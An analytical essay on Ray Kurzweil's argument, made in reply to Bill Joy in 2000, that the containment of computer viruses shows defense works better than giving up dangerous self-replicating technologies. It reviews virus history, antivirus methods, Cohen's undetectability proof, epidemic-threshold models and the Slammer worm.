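# The Computer Virus Precedent: Does It Show That Defense Works Better Than Giving Up a Technology?

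## The 2000 dispute over self-replicating technologies

The computer virus precedent is an argument that society can defend itself against dangerous self-replicating technologies, such as engineered organisms or microscopic machines, without abandoning the fields that produce them. Its supporters point out that computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves, never ended computing, and that people kept them in check without giving up software or networks. The argument comes from Ray Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor's reply to Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*.

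Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped create Java, a technology for Internet software. He said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them. The essay concerns genetics, robotics, and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of single atoms and molecules.

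What set these fields apart, for Joy, was that their products might copy themselves. A bomb goes off once. A robot, an engineered germ or a molecule-sized machine that makes more of its own kind can go on multiplying after its maker has lost control of it, so a small release or a laboratory accident could end in enormous damage. Joy's other worry was about who would have access. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to require large-scale work. He expected the new technologies to require neither, so that individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. His worst cases were an engineered plague and "gray goo", the nanotechnologists' nickname for runaway replicators that crowd out or consume the living world. (A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, whether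 a program, an organism or a machine.)

Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had introduced Joy to nanotechnology in the 1980s, had described the same danger and proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would work as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy rejected the idea because such a shield might attack the biosphere, as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. He also thought that defenses against any of the three technologies would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

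The remaining option was relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing a technology. It can be broad, covering a whole field such as nanotechnology, or fine-grained, covering one dangerous feature or practice. Kurzweil's example of the fine-grained kind was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Under it, nanotechnologists would continue their work but would not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment.

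Kurzweil took Joy to be asking for the broad kind, but Joy did not say exactly where he would draw the line. He wrote of limiting technologies that are "too dangerous" and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons then extended to other countries. According to Joy, the Americans saw that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. This is a good argument against being the first to build something easy to copy. However, it is an argument about weapons, and the United States continued to pursue microbiology after giving them up.

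Joy admitted that his proposal would be harder to police. Companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary markets, and their military and commercial uses were hard to separate. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale and a code of conduct for scientists modeled on the Hippocratic oath. The Register's early notice of the essay, *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, called the inspection plan not very practical.

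Joy himself brought up computer networks, the field of much of his work over the previous 25 years. He pointed out that sending and receiving messages on a network creates an opportunity for replication to get out of control. He called such replication a nuisance that "at worst" disables a machine or takes down a network or a network service, but said that replication in the newer technologies threatened substantial damage in the physical world.

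Joy had already described the main difference between replicating programs and physical replicators in print when Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a test case six months later. The two men disagreed about why the trouble on networks had stayed mild. Joy attributed it to the limited reach of a runaway program, which can stop a computer but causes only inconvenience by doing so. Kurzweil gave much of the credit to the defenses that people had built. The good record of computer networks may offer some reassurance about a replicator that reaches lungs or farmland if Kurzweil was right about the cause, but it offers little if Joy was right.

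### Viruses, worms and the tools against them

The standard definition of a computer virus goes back to Fred Cohen, who began his experiments as a graduate student at the University of Southern California. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen 1987), first presented in 1984, defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The copy runs whenever somebody runs the changed program. Suppose a virus has infected an office worker's word processor and a colleague borrows the disk. When the colleague starts the word processor, the virus can copy itself into the colleague's other programs. NIST, the American standards agency, still gives nearly the same definition in its glossary entry *virus*.

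A worm is a complete program that spreads between computers on its own, without a host program. In 1980, John Shoch of the Xerox research center in Palo Alto built a useful one that looked for idle machines on a network and put them to work on a large problem, according to Dembart in *Security Article Extracts*. Cohen noted that even this worm had accidentally knocked out services. Some programs are both viruses and worms. ILOVEYOU, which spread around the world by e-mail in May 2000, copied itself over picture and music files and also mailed itself onward. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), Senate testimony from the GAO, the audit office of Congress, therefore classed it as both.

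Malware means any malicious software, and NIST treats viruses as one of several categories of it. A program that records passwords as people type them and sends them to a thief is malware even if it never copies itself. The distinction matters because Kurzweil's precedent concerns software that replicates.

Malware often gets into a computer through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Microsoft Word, for instance, could run macros, which are small programs stored in documents. In 1999 the Melissa virus used this feature to mail itself to up to 50 addresses at a time. GAO's *Information Security* (1999) concluded that a weakness in a widely sold product exposes everyone who uses it.

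A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it. After a worm spread through Unix computers on the early Internet in 1988, corrected versions of the programs it had exploited were available. In an article that NIST reproduced, experts reported that some connected systems were still running the old versions.

An antivirus program targets the malware instead of the flaw. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, defines it as a program that monitors a computer or network to identify the major types of malware and to prevent or contain incidents. Time's 1988 article *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* described an early kind that watched the few places in a machine's control software where viruses usually hid. If anything tried to alter those places, the program was supposed to stop everything and alert the user.

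### From the first warnings to 2000

Cohen had tested his viruses on real machines, with permission. Dembart reported that in five trials on a university computer, the virus never took more than an hour to penetrate the whole system, and once took five minutes. The university refused to let him continue.

Cohen then asked his readers to imagine a disease that infects everyone it touches, shows no symptoms, and kills all its victims at one set moment. He wrote that a computer virus built on that pattern, if it could spread through the world's computers, would "likely stop most computer use for a significant period of time" and cause havoc in government, finance, business and universities. Kurzweil recalled this kind of fear in 2000, but he remembered it as a fear that viruses would destroy the network they lived in, while Cohen had written only of a long stoppage.

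Cohen also concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, because computers that share nothing cannot infect one another. Isolation was close to broad relinquishment, since it would have meant giving up most of what a network is for. Although Cohen had raised the alarm about viruses, he rejected this policy because he thought it unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

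Jerry Lobel, who managed computer security at a division of Honeywell, made a narrower proposal. He held that no responsible expert should discuss viruses in public, because a halfway decent programmer could work out how to write one in half a day, and somebody crazy enough would try. Cohen answered that if he could work it out, so could someone vicious, and that it was better for a friendly researcher to work it out first. People were arguing over whether to withhold dangerous knowledge about software replicators about sixteen years before Joy's essay.

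Alarm about computer viruses became widespread in 1988. Time reported that viruses had hit an estimated 250,000 computers in the previous nine months. It quoted Donn Parker, a computer-crime expert at SRI International, who called the existing viruses "child's play" and feared that later ones could threaten the country's most vital systems. One radical proposal from computer columnists was to disconnect machines permanently from all data networks and telephone lines. In *Computer Systems Under Siege*, Cohen told McLellan (1988) that an intruder could open up an international network of thousands of computers within days.

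McLellan also spoke to William Murray, a security consultant, who conceded that no general defense against viruses existed. Murray thought the obvious countermeasures, such as restricting the exchange of information, were almost as disruptive as an attack. Still, he did not expect the worst, because most people want the world to work and are not much tempted to bring it down. He said that many of society's vulnerabilities go unexploited. This is a third explanation for the mildness of computer viruses, besides Joy's and Kurzweil's, and it depends on neither defenses nor the limits of what software can damage.

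Some of the alarm was salesmanship. Time remarked that security consultants and the computer press both had an interest in making the threat sound dramatic. Predictions of how many machines would lose their data to the Michelangelo virus on 6 March 1992 ran into the millions. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, reported that the worldwide disaster never came. Michelangelo was not very common, and they had estimated that it would destroy the data on only about as many machines as would lose a hard disk that day to random hardware failure. The three worked in the antivirus industry, at IBM, and had followed several hundred thousand PCs for six years. They found that thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than one in ten had ever turned up in a real incident among those machines. They concluded that antivirus software could be remarkably effective inside a single organization,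 but that changes in the machines and operating systems people used did more to explain the large changes in how common viruses were worldwide.

By the spring of 2000 there were more than 53,000 named viruses, and antivirus firms were identifying 20 to 30 new ones a day, up from three or four in 1995. GAO reported the federal warning center's view that most were either relatively harmless or stoppable with existing antivirus software. Infections still became more common. Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* (2000) reproduces annual survey results from ICSA Labs, a security laboratory, which show monthly infections per 1,000 PCs rising from 10 in early 1996 to 91 in early 2000.

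The level of virus encounters is doubtful. *Virus Threat's Bad And Getting Worse* (Featherly, 2000) reports an average from the 2000 survey of only about 14 encounters a month per 1,000 machines between 1998 and early 2000. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other series, and the company behind the survey made its money from virus protection. Both accounts show the same direction of change, however, and only one of the 300 organizations in the survey said it had not encountered a virus.

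When Joy and Kurzweil wrote, viruses were more common than ever, and people were connecting more computers to the Internet all the time. "Contained" can only mean here that computing kept growing even though nobody had eliminated viruses.

Like Kurzweil, Brown and Duguid (2001) found this reassuring. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Joy that took his fear of self-replication seriously, they observed that any replicator depends on its surroundings, which people can often change. A computer user can disconnect from the network or, as a last resort, switch off the computer. The connections that carry a virus also carry the cure, and they bring together the people looking for one. But a user can switch the computer on again the next morning, whereas much of what Joy feared losing could not be restored, so it is unclear what the containment of computer viruses shows about other dangers.

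## Kurzweil's argument, premise by premise

In his October 2000 reply to Joy, Kurzweil discussed computer viruses in three short paragraphs. He called them a "test case" from which people could take "a small measure of comfort". Despite early fears for the network, he wrote, an "immune system" had evolved in response to viruses and had been largely effective. "Immune system" was his metaphor for the antivirus firms, patches, filters and responders that resist malware. He put the damage from self-replicating software at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers and communication links.

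Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses do not kill, while an engineered germ might. He accepted the difference but thought it helped his case. Because computer viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to write and release them, and everyone else is fairly relaxed about fighting them. People would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill on a large scale. If a relaxed effort had been enough against many attackers, a serious effort should work better against fewer.

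In the rest of the essay, Kurzweil argued against broad relinquishment on grounds unrelated to computer viruses. He argued that giving up biotechnology would abandon people with cancer and other diseases. Nanotechnology resulted from miniaturization in many separate projects, so nobody could stop it as a single effort. A ban would also drive research underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. Kurzweil also supported some restraints, including fine-grained relinquishment, regulatory oversight and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He needed the virus example only to show that people can defend themselves against something that copies itself.

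### How the argument changed between 2001 and 2011

Joy and Kurzweil appeared together on a panel at Washington National Cathedral on 19 November 2001. Joy thought defense was weaker than offense. Kurzweil (2001), in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species*, answered that it was not necessarily weaker, and cited the computer virus as an example. His new point was that if someone had released the viruses of 2001 into the unprepared world of six or seven years earlier, the damage would no longer have been a small fraction of the benefit. He argued that it stayed small because defenses had improved in the meantime. Kurzweil thought Joy's scenarios sounded hopeless because they set future weapons against present-day defenses.

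This is a fair reply to Joy, but it makes the argument depend on the defenses arriving in time. To help ensure they would, Kurzweil asked for a new federal program for defensive technology, with a budget as large as the existing budgets of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. For every dollar the country spent on new technologies, it would spend another on protection from their downsides.

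*Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century* (2002), an audience member's notes on the evening, includes Joy's side. Joy cited antibiotics, a technical defense that was failing because bacteria were becoming resistant. He also said that society could not afford progress because it could not afford to defend itself against it. According to the notes, Kurzweil said software viruses prove that technological defense can work, which is a weaker claim than saying it will. On 7 December the two men recorded another discussion, the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001), about whether to embrace such technologies or try to stop them.

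Kurzweil was bolder in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a panel discussion that Partisan Review printed the following year. The moderator, Edward Rothstein, asked whether some kinds of inquiry should stop because of their "Faustian dangers". Kurzweil replied that viruses had become more sophisticated, as the pessimists predicted, but that defensive systems had kept pace. People had managed this while being "fairly lackadaisical" about a threat that generally destroyed only files. Against lethal replicators, he predicted, the effort would be "hundreds of times more intense" and the results would probably be even better. In 2000 he had promised a stronger response to a deadlier threat, but had not said that it would succeed.

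On 9 April 2003 Kurzweil took the argument to the House Committee on Science, which was considering a bill on nanotechnology research. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he no longer simply accepted that computer viruses cannot kill. He noted that people relied on software to monitor patients in critical care, fly airplanes and guide weapons in Iraq, so a virus might cause deaths. He still maintained that the fact that viruses are usually harmless strengthened his case. He also told the committee that the defense against viruses had succeeded in an industry that was unregulated and did not certify its practitioners. He contrasted this with biotechnology, where drug regulation slows the people developing defenses but not the terrorist.

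Kurzweil gave his longest version of the argument in 2005. He wrote that people had largely controlled harmful software because the knowledge they needed was widely available to responsible practitioners. He thought that restricting this knowledge would have slowed every response and probably shifted the balance toward more destructive uses, such as viruses that modify themselves. He also said that programmers had built the software immune system without an overall design, by responding to one new challenge after another and developing rules of thumb for spotting threats early. From this he inferred that a similar immune system for nanotechnology would develop even if no one made an explicit effort to create it, although he still wanted governments to invest in one.

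In a talk published by the futurist organization Terasem, Kurzweil (2006) went from noting the lack of regulation to giving it as one of the reasons the immune system against computer viruses had worked well. Neither programmers nor their products needed certification, and defenders could release a new remedy without permission. Virus writers had equal access to the tools. He said the defense could answer even a very clever new virus within hours or days, and that nobody had taken the Internet down "for even a few seconds".

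In 2000 Kurzweil had offered the computer virus as a reason for comfort about future dangers, but by 2011 he was using it to recommend what to build. *Ray Kurzweil* (2011), a press summary of a February 2011 interview, describes his proposal that the information security industry should be a model for dealing with pandemics and bioterrorism. Antivirus firms constantly detect new threats, take them apart and distribute a cure, and Kurzweil wanted biological defenses to work in the same networked way and at a comparable speed. If those defenses still have to be modeled on antivirus firms, they do not yet have the firms' advantages, so someone could accept all of his advice and be more worried about pandemics than before.

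### The five premises

Kurzweil never set out his reasoning in numbered steps. The versions from 2000 to 2011 together contain five premises, some of which he argued for and some of which he mostly took for granted:

1. People contained self-replicating software, at a cost that is small beside the benefit of computing.
2. They did so by technical defense, not by restraint.
3. Defense worked because knowledge was open and the software industry was unregulated.
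4. A deadlier replicator would have fewer willing makers and meet a stronger defense.
5. Engineered organisms, nanomachines and AI resemble computer viruses in the respects that made defense work.

Kurzweil supported premise 1 with a ratio of damage to benefit, which he changed over time. By November 2001 he had dropped the figure of one-tenth of 1 percent and called the damage just "a small fraction" of the benefit, as he did again in 2003 and 2005. In 2006 he admitted that viruses caused billions of dollars of damage and said that the benefit was "hundreds of times greater". That would put the damage between a tenth of 1 percent and 1 percent of the benefit, which is more than he had allowed in 2000.

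He showed no calculation for either number, and they have very different implications. If viruses did $10 billion of damage in a year, the 2000 figure would make computers and communication links worth well over $10 trillion that year, roughly what the whole American economy produced in 2000. A benefit of 300 times the damage would be $3 trillion. It is also unclear whether he counted spending on antivirus software and repairs. The exact number may not matter much for his purpose, since few people in 2006 would have given up computers whichever figure was right. However, a low ratio of damage to benefit does not show how much damage the defenses prevented. The ratio would also be low if Joy was right that runaway programs could do only limited harm in the first place.

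For premise 2, Kurzweil relied on an observation he repeated in nearly every version of the argument after 2001, that no one proposed getting rid of computers or the Internet because of viruses. This is evidence that nobody chose broad relinquishment, but it doesn't show whether people held back in narrower ways, such as by not publishing something or not building a risky feature. Kurzweil himself described one kind of restraint in 2005, when he wrote that the vast majority of virus authors would not release their programs if they thought the programs would kill people. If he was right, the record was mild partly because the attackers had scruples. The security consultant William Murray had made much the same point in 1988.

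Premise 3 combines two independent claims, since knowledge can circulate freely in a tightly regulated industry and an unregulated firm can keep its knowledge secret. Kurzweil was also inconsistent about who should have the knowledge. In 2005 he wrote of "responsible practitioners", but in 2006 he described a system in which attackers had the same tools as everyone else and said that it worked extremely well. For nanotechnology he endorsed the Foresight Institute's guidelines, one of which would restrict the capability to develop molecular manufacturing, as far as possible, to responsible actors who had agreed to the rules. This is a reasonable precaution, but it is the opposite of the openness he credited with controlling viruses.

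Kurzweil's claim that secrecy would have made things worse is counterfactual. His reason was that defenders who know less respond more slowly. But secrecy might also have slowed the attackers, and he did not try to estimate which effect would have been larger.

Premise 4 contains two predictions, one about the people who make replicators and one about those who defend against them. The virus record is only indirect evidence for or against these predictions, because the viruses Kurzweil had in mind were mostly not lethal. His evidence for the second was the American response to the attacks of September 2001, which he mentioned to Congress as an example of how seriously a country takes a lethal threat. The same attacks cast doubt on the first. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that security usually relies on people wanting to stay alive, and that this doesn't work against an enemy who does not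 want to.

The examples he gave in 2003 do not fit easily with premise 4 either. If viruses can already kill through hospital equipment and airplanes, they are more like engineered germs, and their containment is better evidence about germs. But to that extent, he can no longer say that defenders succeeded with only modest effort against a harmless threat. Kurzweil claimed support both from the harmlessness of most viruses and from the dangerous exceptions. That is consistent only if he treated the two groups separately, and he cited no record of how defenses had performed in the dangerous cases.

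Premise 5 extends the argument from software to everything else. Kurzweil never defended it in general, though he did discuss exceptions. He thought regulation made biotechnology different, and in 2005 he concluded that people could not be as confident about defending against its abuse. Anyone who accepts premise 3 has to agree, because if computer defenses succeeded due to a lack of regulation, a heavily regulated field differs from computing in a way that matters. Kurzweil's remedy was to streamline the regulations. He made an even larger exception for AI more intelligent than people, and thought no purely technical strategy would work against it.

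### The modest conclusion and the strong one

These premises can lead to two conclusions. The modest one is that the record of computer viruses is somewhat reassuring, because it proves that defense against a self-replicating threat is possible. The strong one is that defense is a better policy than relinquishment for dangerous technologies in general.

The modest conclusion requires little more than premises 1 and 2. A single case in which defense won, even an unusual one, is enough to refute the claim that defense always loses to a replicator. Kurzweil used the example this way at the cathedral, when he denied that defense is *necessarily* weaker, and it is a sound reply to that claim. Joy could have answered by claiming only that defense usually loses, or that it loses when the replicator is physical. His remarks about antibiotics suggest that this was closer to what he believed.

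The strong conclusion requires all five premises and also a comparison between defense and relinquishment. Nobody has tried relinquishing software, so the virus record provides some evidence of how defense performs but no direct evidence of how relinquishment would have performed. Kurzweil came nearest to the strong conclusion in 2005, when he wrote that the surest way to prevent effective defenses would be to give up the pursuit of knowledge in broad areas. He had earlier treated the control of software viruses as a small comfort, but here he cited it in the next lines to argue that broad relinquishment is dangerous.

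But most of Kurzweil's case against broad relinquishment did not rely on computer viruses, and others made it without them. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More used the example of nuclear weapons, whose spread countries had failed to stop even though the weapons were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. More thought there was practically no chance that every company, government and hidden group would give up technologies that also promised wealth and health. If only the cautious gave them up, they would disarm themselves and leave the power to people full of hatred. He accepted voluntary fine-grained relinquishment where a safer technical path existed, but he expected less careful developers to ignore it, so he wanted faster work on defenses. His argument does not mention computer viruses, and whether he is right that relinquishment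 cannot work does not depend on how well antivirus software has performed.

Kurzweil included caveats in most versions of the precedent. He told Congress that software viruses "always will remain" a concern. In 2005 he wrote that the battle against them "will never end", that people were relying more and more on critical software, and that self-replicating weapons would become more destructive. He said that nobody could promise to prevent all misuse. In 2006 he called the immune system chaotic and conceded that it "does not work perfectly".

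The most important of these caveats concerns speed. Kurzweil described offense and defense as being in a race, and said that society should keep its defenses a step or more ahead of the destructive technologies, or at least "no more than a quick step behind". Being a quick step behind a computer virus is usually tolerable, because people who lose files before the remedy arrives can restore what they can from backups. Deaths from a lethal germ can't be reversed. An equally fast response would therefore produce a much worse result, so the strong conclusion needs a faster defense than the one that has done well enough for computers.

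### What one favorable case can prove

Kurzweil argues by analogy: one case had certain features and a certain outcome, a second case shares those features, and so the second case will probably have the same outcome. The strength of such an argument depends on whether the shared features produced the outcome. Suppose a town has put out hundreds of kitchen fires with hand extinguishers, and someone infers that it can cope with a forest fire because both kinds of fire spread by themselves. The extinguishers worked because someone was usually in the room while the fire was small, but a forest fire may start with nobody nearby.

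Joy and Kurzweil both emphasized the similarity of self-replication, which explains why a small release could become a large problem but not why people were able to stop it. Kurzweil attributed their success to responses within hours or days, widely available knowledge, and the freedom to release a remedy without approval. If he was right about what made the defense work, the analogy is stronger for fields that share these features than for fields that don't.

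It is hard to tell from a single case whether he was right. Computing in those years had fairly open knowledge and little regulation, but its attackers also mostly did not want to kill anyone, and the damage was seldom fatal. Any of these conditions could account for the mild outcome. Nearly all of the tens of thousands of viruses appeared under the same conditions, so they can show that the outcome was no fluke under those conditions, but not which condition was responsible. They therefore cannot settle the disagreement among Joy, Kurzweil and Murray about why viruses had stayed mild.

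A clean record is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than about routine damage. The collapse that pessimists had feared did not happen in the eighteen years between the alarm of 1988 and Kurzweil's talk of 2006. But even if the chance of collapse had been 2 percent every year, eighteen years would have passed without one about 70 percent of the time. The record is therefore good evidence against the view that collapse was close to certain, but weak evidence that the risk of such an irreversible event was small enough to accept.

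Kurzweil's argument is weakened further because he chose computer viruses as his "test case" after the defense had gone well, and a test normally begins before anyone knows the result. Joy did the same in the other direction when he picked antibiotics. Both examples are real, but neither man said how many others he had passed over. A fairer method would be to list the dangerous technologies that people have tried to control, by defense or by restraint, and tally the outcomes.

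Kurzweil's 2005 discussion contains two entries for such a list, and neither favors the strong conclusion. The first is gene splicing. In the 1970s biologists paused the work for ten months and then agreed on rules that included physical containment and bans on certain types of experiment. Kurzweil wrote that scientists had followed these rules strictly, with no reported accidents in thirty years. Temporary and fine-grained restraint succeeded here, and by his account it had a better safety record than antivirus software. As evidence, this case has the same weakness as the virus case, because the experiments may never have been as dangerous as people feared.

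The second is the copying of music files. Discussing a proposal to keep nanomachines from multiplying by encrypting the codes they would need to copy themselves, Kurzweil warned that people had easily defeated the protections against unauthorized copying of music, and that information can spread freely once someone removes its protection. The same unregulated industry had thus failed in another attempt to control copying by technical means. The comparison is not exact, because people wanted the music, unlike the viruses. But it is a reason to doubt that technical control of replication works well whenever the software industry attempts it.

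A single favorable case can still be strong evidence if its cause can be traced. If computer viruses stay contained because defenders can copy a remedy onto millions of machines almost for free, the question is whether a vaccine or a defensive nanomachine could spread as cheaply and quickly. The answer would depend on how the two defenses work, and it would matter less that Kurzweil had only one precedent or that he chose it because it turned out well.

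## How defenses stop a self-replicating program

Someone has to find a virus and work out how to recognize it before an antivirus firm can send customers a remedy, and the remedy only helps machines it reaches in time. In the early 1990s, people did most of this work by hand. *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (Kephart, 1994) describes this process and IBM's plan to automate it.

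### From a captured sample to a protected machine

When a new virus appeared, an informal international group of collectors, many of them in the antivirus business, passed copies to one another. An expert then read the virus's machine code to learn what it did and how it attached itself to other programs. The expert also picked a signature from the code, a run of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that occurs in every copy of the virus and is unlikely to occur in a legitimate program. A scanner on the customer's machine searches files and memory for those bytes. Because a signature covers only a small piece of the virus, the scanner can also catch variants that differ elsewhere. Most viruses leave the infected program working, since a broken program would attract attention, so the antivirus firm can usually also supply a routine that removes the virus.

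The analysis could take several hours or days. The firm then sent out the new signature in its next update, typically monthly, and customers had to install it. According to Kephart, many customers were using antivirus software more than a year out of date.

A signature does not work against a virus that nobody has captured, so antivirus firms added two more general tools. An integrity checker reports any change to a file, and an activity monitor looks for behavior that is common in viruses but rare in ordinary programs. Both can reveal an unknown virus, but they often cannot identify it, and they raise false alarms about legitimate activity. Users who get too many false alarms start to ignore the warnings.

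Kephart's group at IBM used the general tools to trigger a search for new viruses. If the tools raised an alarm and the scanner found no known virus, the system opened, copied and ran decoy programs that existed only to become infected. If a decoy changed, it almost certainly contained a new virus. Other software then chose a signature for the virus by comparing candidates with half a gigabyte of ordinary programs and keeping the one least likely to occur in them. In the laboratory, these tools captured more than 2,000 viruses in three years. They let IBM keep up with new viruses with one expert working half-time, while some competitors employed a dozen or more.

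ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999) reported that Symantec was releasing a commercial version, the Digital Immune System, in phases. A customer's computer or firewall would send a suspicious file to IBM or Symantec, and a cure made for one customer would go to all of them. The system was meant to deliver cures within hours and eventually minutes. According to MIT Technology Review, Symantec's analysts had needed six hours to produce a cure for the Melissa virus in March 1999, and IBM's automated system could do it in 40 minutes.

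Patches and firewalls can stop a virus without recognizing it. A patch removes a flaw, so it also stops attacks that need that flaw but that nobody has written yet. A firewall sits between a network and the outside world and drops traffic that its rules forbid. A rule might block one computer's address, or a port, which is a numbered channel that a particular service uses. Some firewalls can also search messages for a worm's signature. A firewall leaves the flaw on the machines behind it, but an administrator can protect all of them from outside attack by changing one rule.

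### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine every other program and always report correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose a perfect detector, D, existed. An attacker could make D wrong by writing a program, C, that first runs D on C. C then infects other programs if D reports that C is harmless, and does nothing if D reports that C is a virus.

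D is wrong in both cases, because a program that never infects anything is not a virus and a program that infects others is one. The proof works for any D, so a perfect detector cannot exist, even with a faster computer or a cleverer design.

Cohen argued that watching what programs do, instead of inspecting their code, does not avoid the problem. His example was a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program. A compiler can produce a new version of itself, so it is a virus under his definition, even though it is a legitimate tool. To know when a compiler is about to do harm, a detector would have to judge the compiler's input, and the same contradiction arises. He also proved that no program can always tell whether two pieces of code are versions of the same virus. This limits what signatures can catch, because a virus can rewrite itself as it spreads.

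However, the proof does not make any particular virus undetectable. Once defenders have a copy of C, they can add its signature to their list. Cohen noted that for any given virus, some scheme can detect it, and that for any given scheme, some virus can get around it. His result means that defenders' work will never be finished, as Kurzweil accepted, but not that their defenses have to fail.

Cohen also suggested that defenders accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. For example, a system could raise an alarm when a program does something unusual more than a set number of times. An attacker who knows the limit can write a virus that stays below it, but that virus will spread more slowly. Slowing a virus may be enough to stop it, because a defense can end an outbreak without catching every copy.

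### The epidemic threshold

In 1991 Kephart and his IBM colleague Steve White adapted a standard model of infectious disease to computer viruses. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), give their equation for a network in which all machines have similar amounts of contact. In terms of I, the share of machines infected, it becomes:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − dI

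The left side is the rate at which the infected share changes. On the right, b is the rate at which one infected machine would infect others if all the others were clean, and d is the rate at which people clean infected machines. The equation includes the factor (1 − I) because reaching a machine that already has the virus doesn't increase the number of infected machines. The model assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the same virus again.

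Suppose that b is 0.2 per day and d is 0.1 per day. An infected machine then passes on the virus about once every five days and stays infected for ten days on average, so at first each infection leads to two more, and the number of infected machines doubles about every seven days. Growth slows as clean machines become scarcer, and it stops when machines are being cleaned as fast as others are being infected. At that point I = 1 − d/b = 0.5, so half of all machines are infected at any time, although not always the same ones.

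If people clean machines faster, so that d is 0.25, an infection lasts four days on average and leads to 0.8 new ones. The number of infected machines then falls by at least 5 percent a day, and the virus dies out. The threshold is where d equals b. People in this example stopped the virus by finding it after four days instead of ten, without preventing it from infecting machines or finding it at once.

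A scanner that only some people use can have the same effect. If each infection would otherwise lead to two more, as in the earlier case, and slightly more than half of all machines have a scanner that blocks the virus, then more than half of the attempts to spread will fail. Each infection then leads to fewer than one new infection. The outbreak ends even though nearly half of the machines have no protection, so Cohen's proof matters less in practice than it might seem to. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, found that many viruses were below the threshold, which partly explains why so few of them had turned up in real incidents.

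Viruses can also fall below the threshold by accident. The Jerusalem virus, which infected program files, was one of the most common viruses in 1990, but White, Kephart and Chess saw only one incident in the first part of 1995. They attributed the decline of such viruses to Windows 3.0 and 3.1, which often could not start on a machine that had one in memory. Users had to remove the virus before they could go back to work, even if they didn't know they had one. Viruses that infected the start-up sector of a disk usually did not stop Windows from running, and they became more common.

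Existing antivirus programs could detect the common viruses of both types, so better detection does not explain why only one type declined. People cleaned up file viruses faster because Windows was fragile. The decline of the Jerusalem virus is good evidence for the threshold model but poor evidence for premise 2, which credits technical defense.

The model's weakest assumption is that all machines have similar amounts of contact. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), analyzed reports of 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Successful viruses infected only a tiny share of computers. Yet the characteristic lifetime of viruses was about 14 months for some groups and six to nine months for others, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report.

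The equal-contact model can produce such a low, steady level of infection only if b is barely larger than d. If b is 0.2, for instance, d must be 0.198 to keep 1 percent of machines infected. It would be a strange coincidence if many different viruses all had rates this close to the threshold.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attributed the pattern to the unevenness of real networks, where most machines have few connections and a few hubs have very many. A hub is likely to catch a virus and can then pass it to many others, so the virus can survive even if it spreads poorly between ordinary machines. In their model, the threshold disappears as the network becomes very large, but a virus that spreads slowly infects only a very small share of machines.

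Their approximate formula for this share is 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where λ is the rate of infection along one connection divided by the rate of cleaning, and m is the smallest number of connections a machine has. If m is 3, machines have six connections on average, and when λ is 0.1, about 7 percent of them stay infected. The same virus would die out if every machine had exactly six connections, because each infection would lead to only about 0.6 new ones. On the uneven network, halving λ to 0.05 still leaves about a quarter of 1 percent of machines infected.

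Chakrabarti and colleagues later derived a threshold for any network, however uneven. It is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which machines connect to which. A real network therefore has a threshold, but it may be very low, because this eigenvalue tends to be high in networks with large hubs. Protecting a hub helps much more than protecting an average machine, and defenders can find one without a complete map. They can choose a machine at random and protect one of its neighbors, which will probably be a hub.

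Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought viruses' long lifetimes depended more on whether people took protective measures than on how soon a remedy existed. Kurzweil's 2006 claim that the software immune system responds "within hours, or days" describes the development of remedies, which was already fast.

### When a worm spreads faster than the response

Whether hours or days is fast enough depends on how quickly the malware spreads. The viruses that White, Kephart and Chess studied took months or years to become widespread, so a cure that arrived within days was early. But three years before Kurzweil made his claim, the Slammer worm spread around the world in about ten minutes.

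The Slammer worm appeared slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft database software and looked for vulnerable machines by sending copies of itself to random Internet addresses. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the outbreak partly from traffic sent to unused addresses, where almost anything that arrived had to be a random probe. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes, the worm was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and its growth slowed because parts of the network could carry no more traffic. Within ten minutes, it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines.

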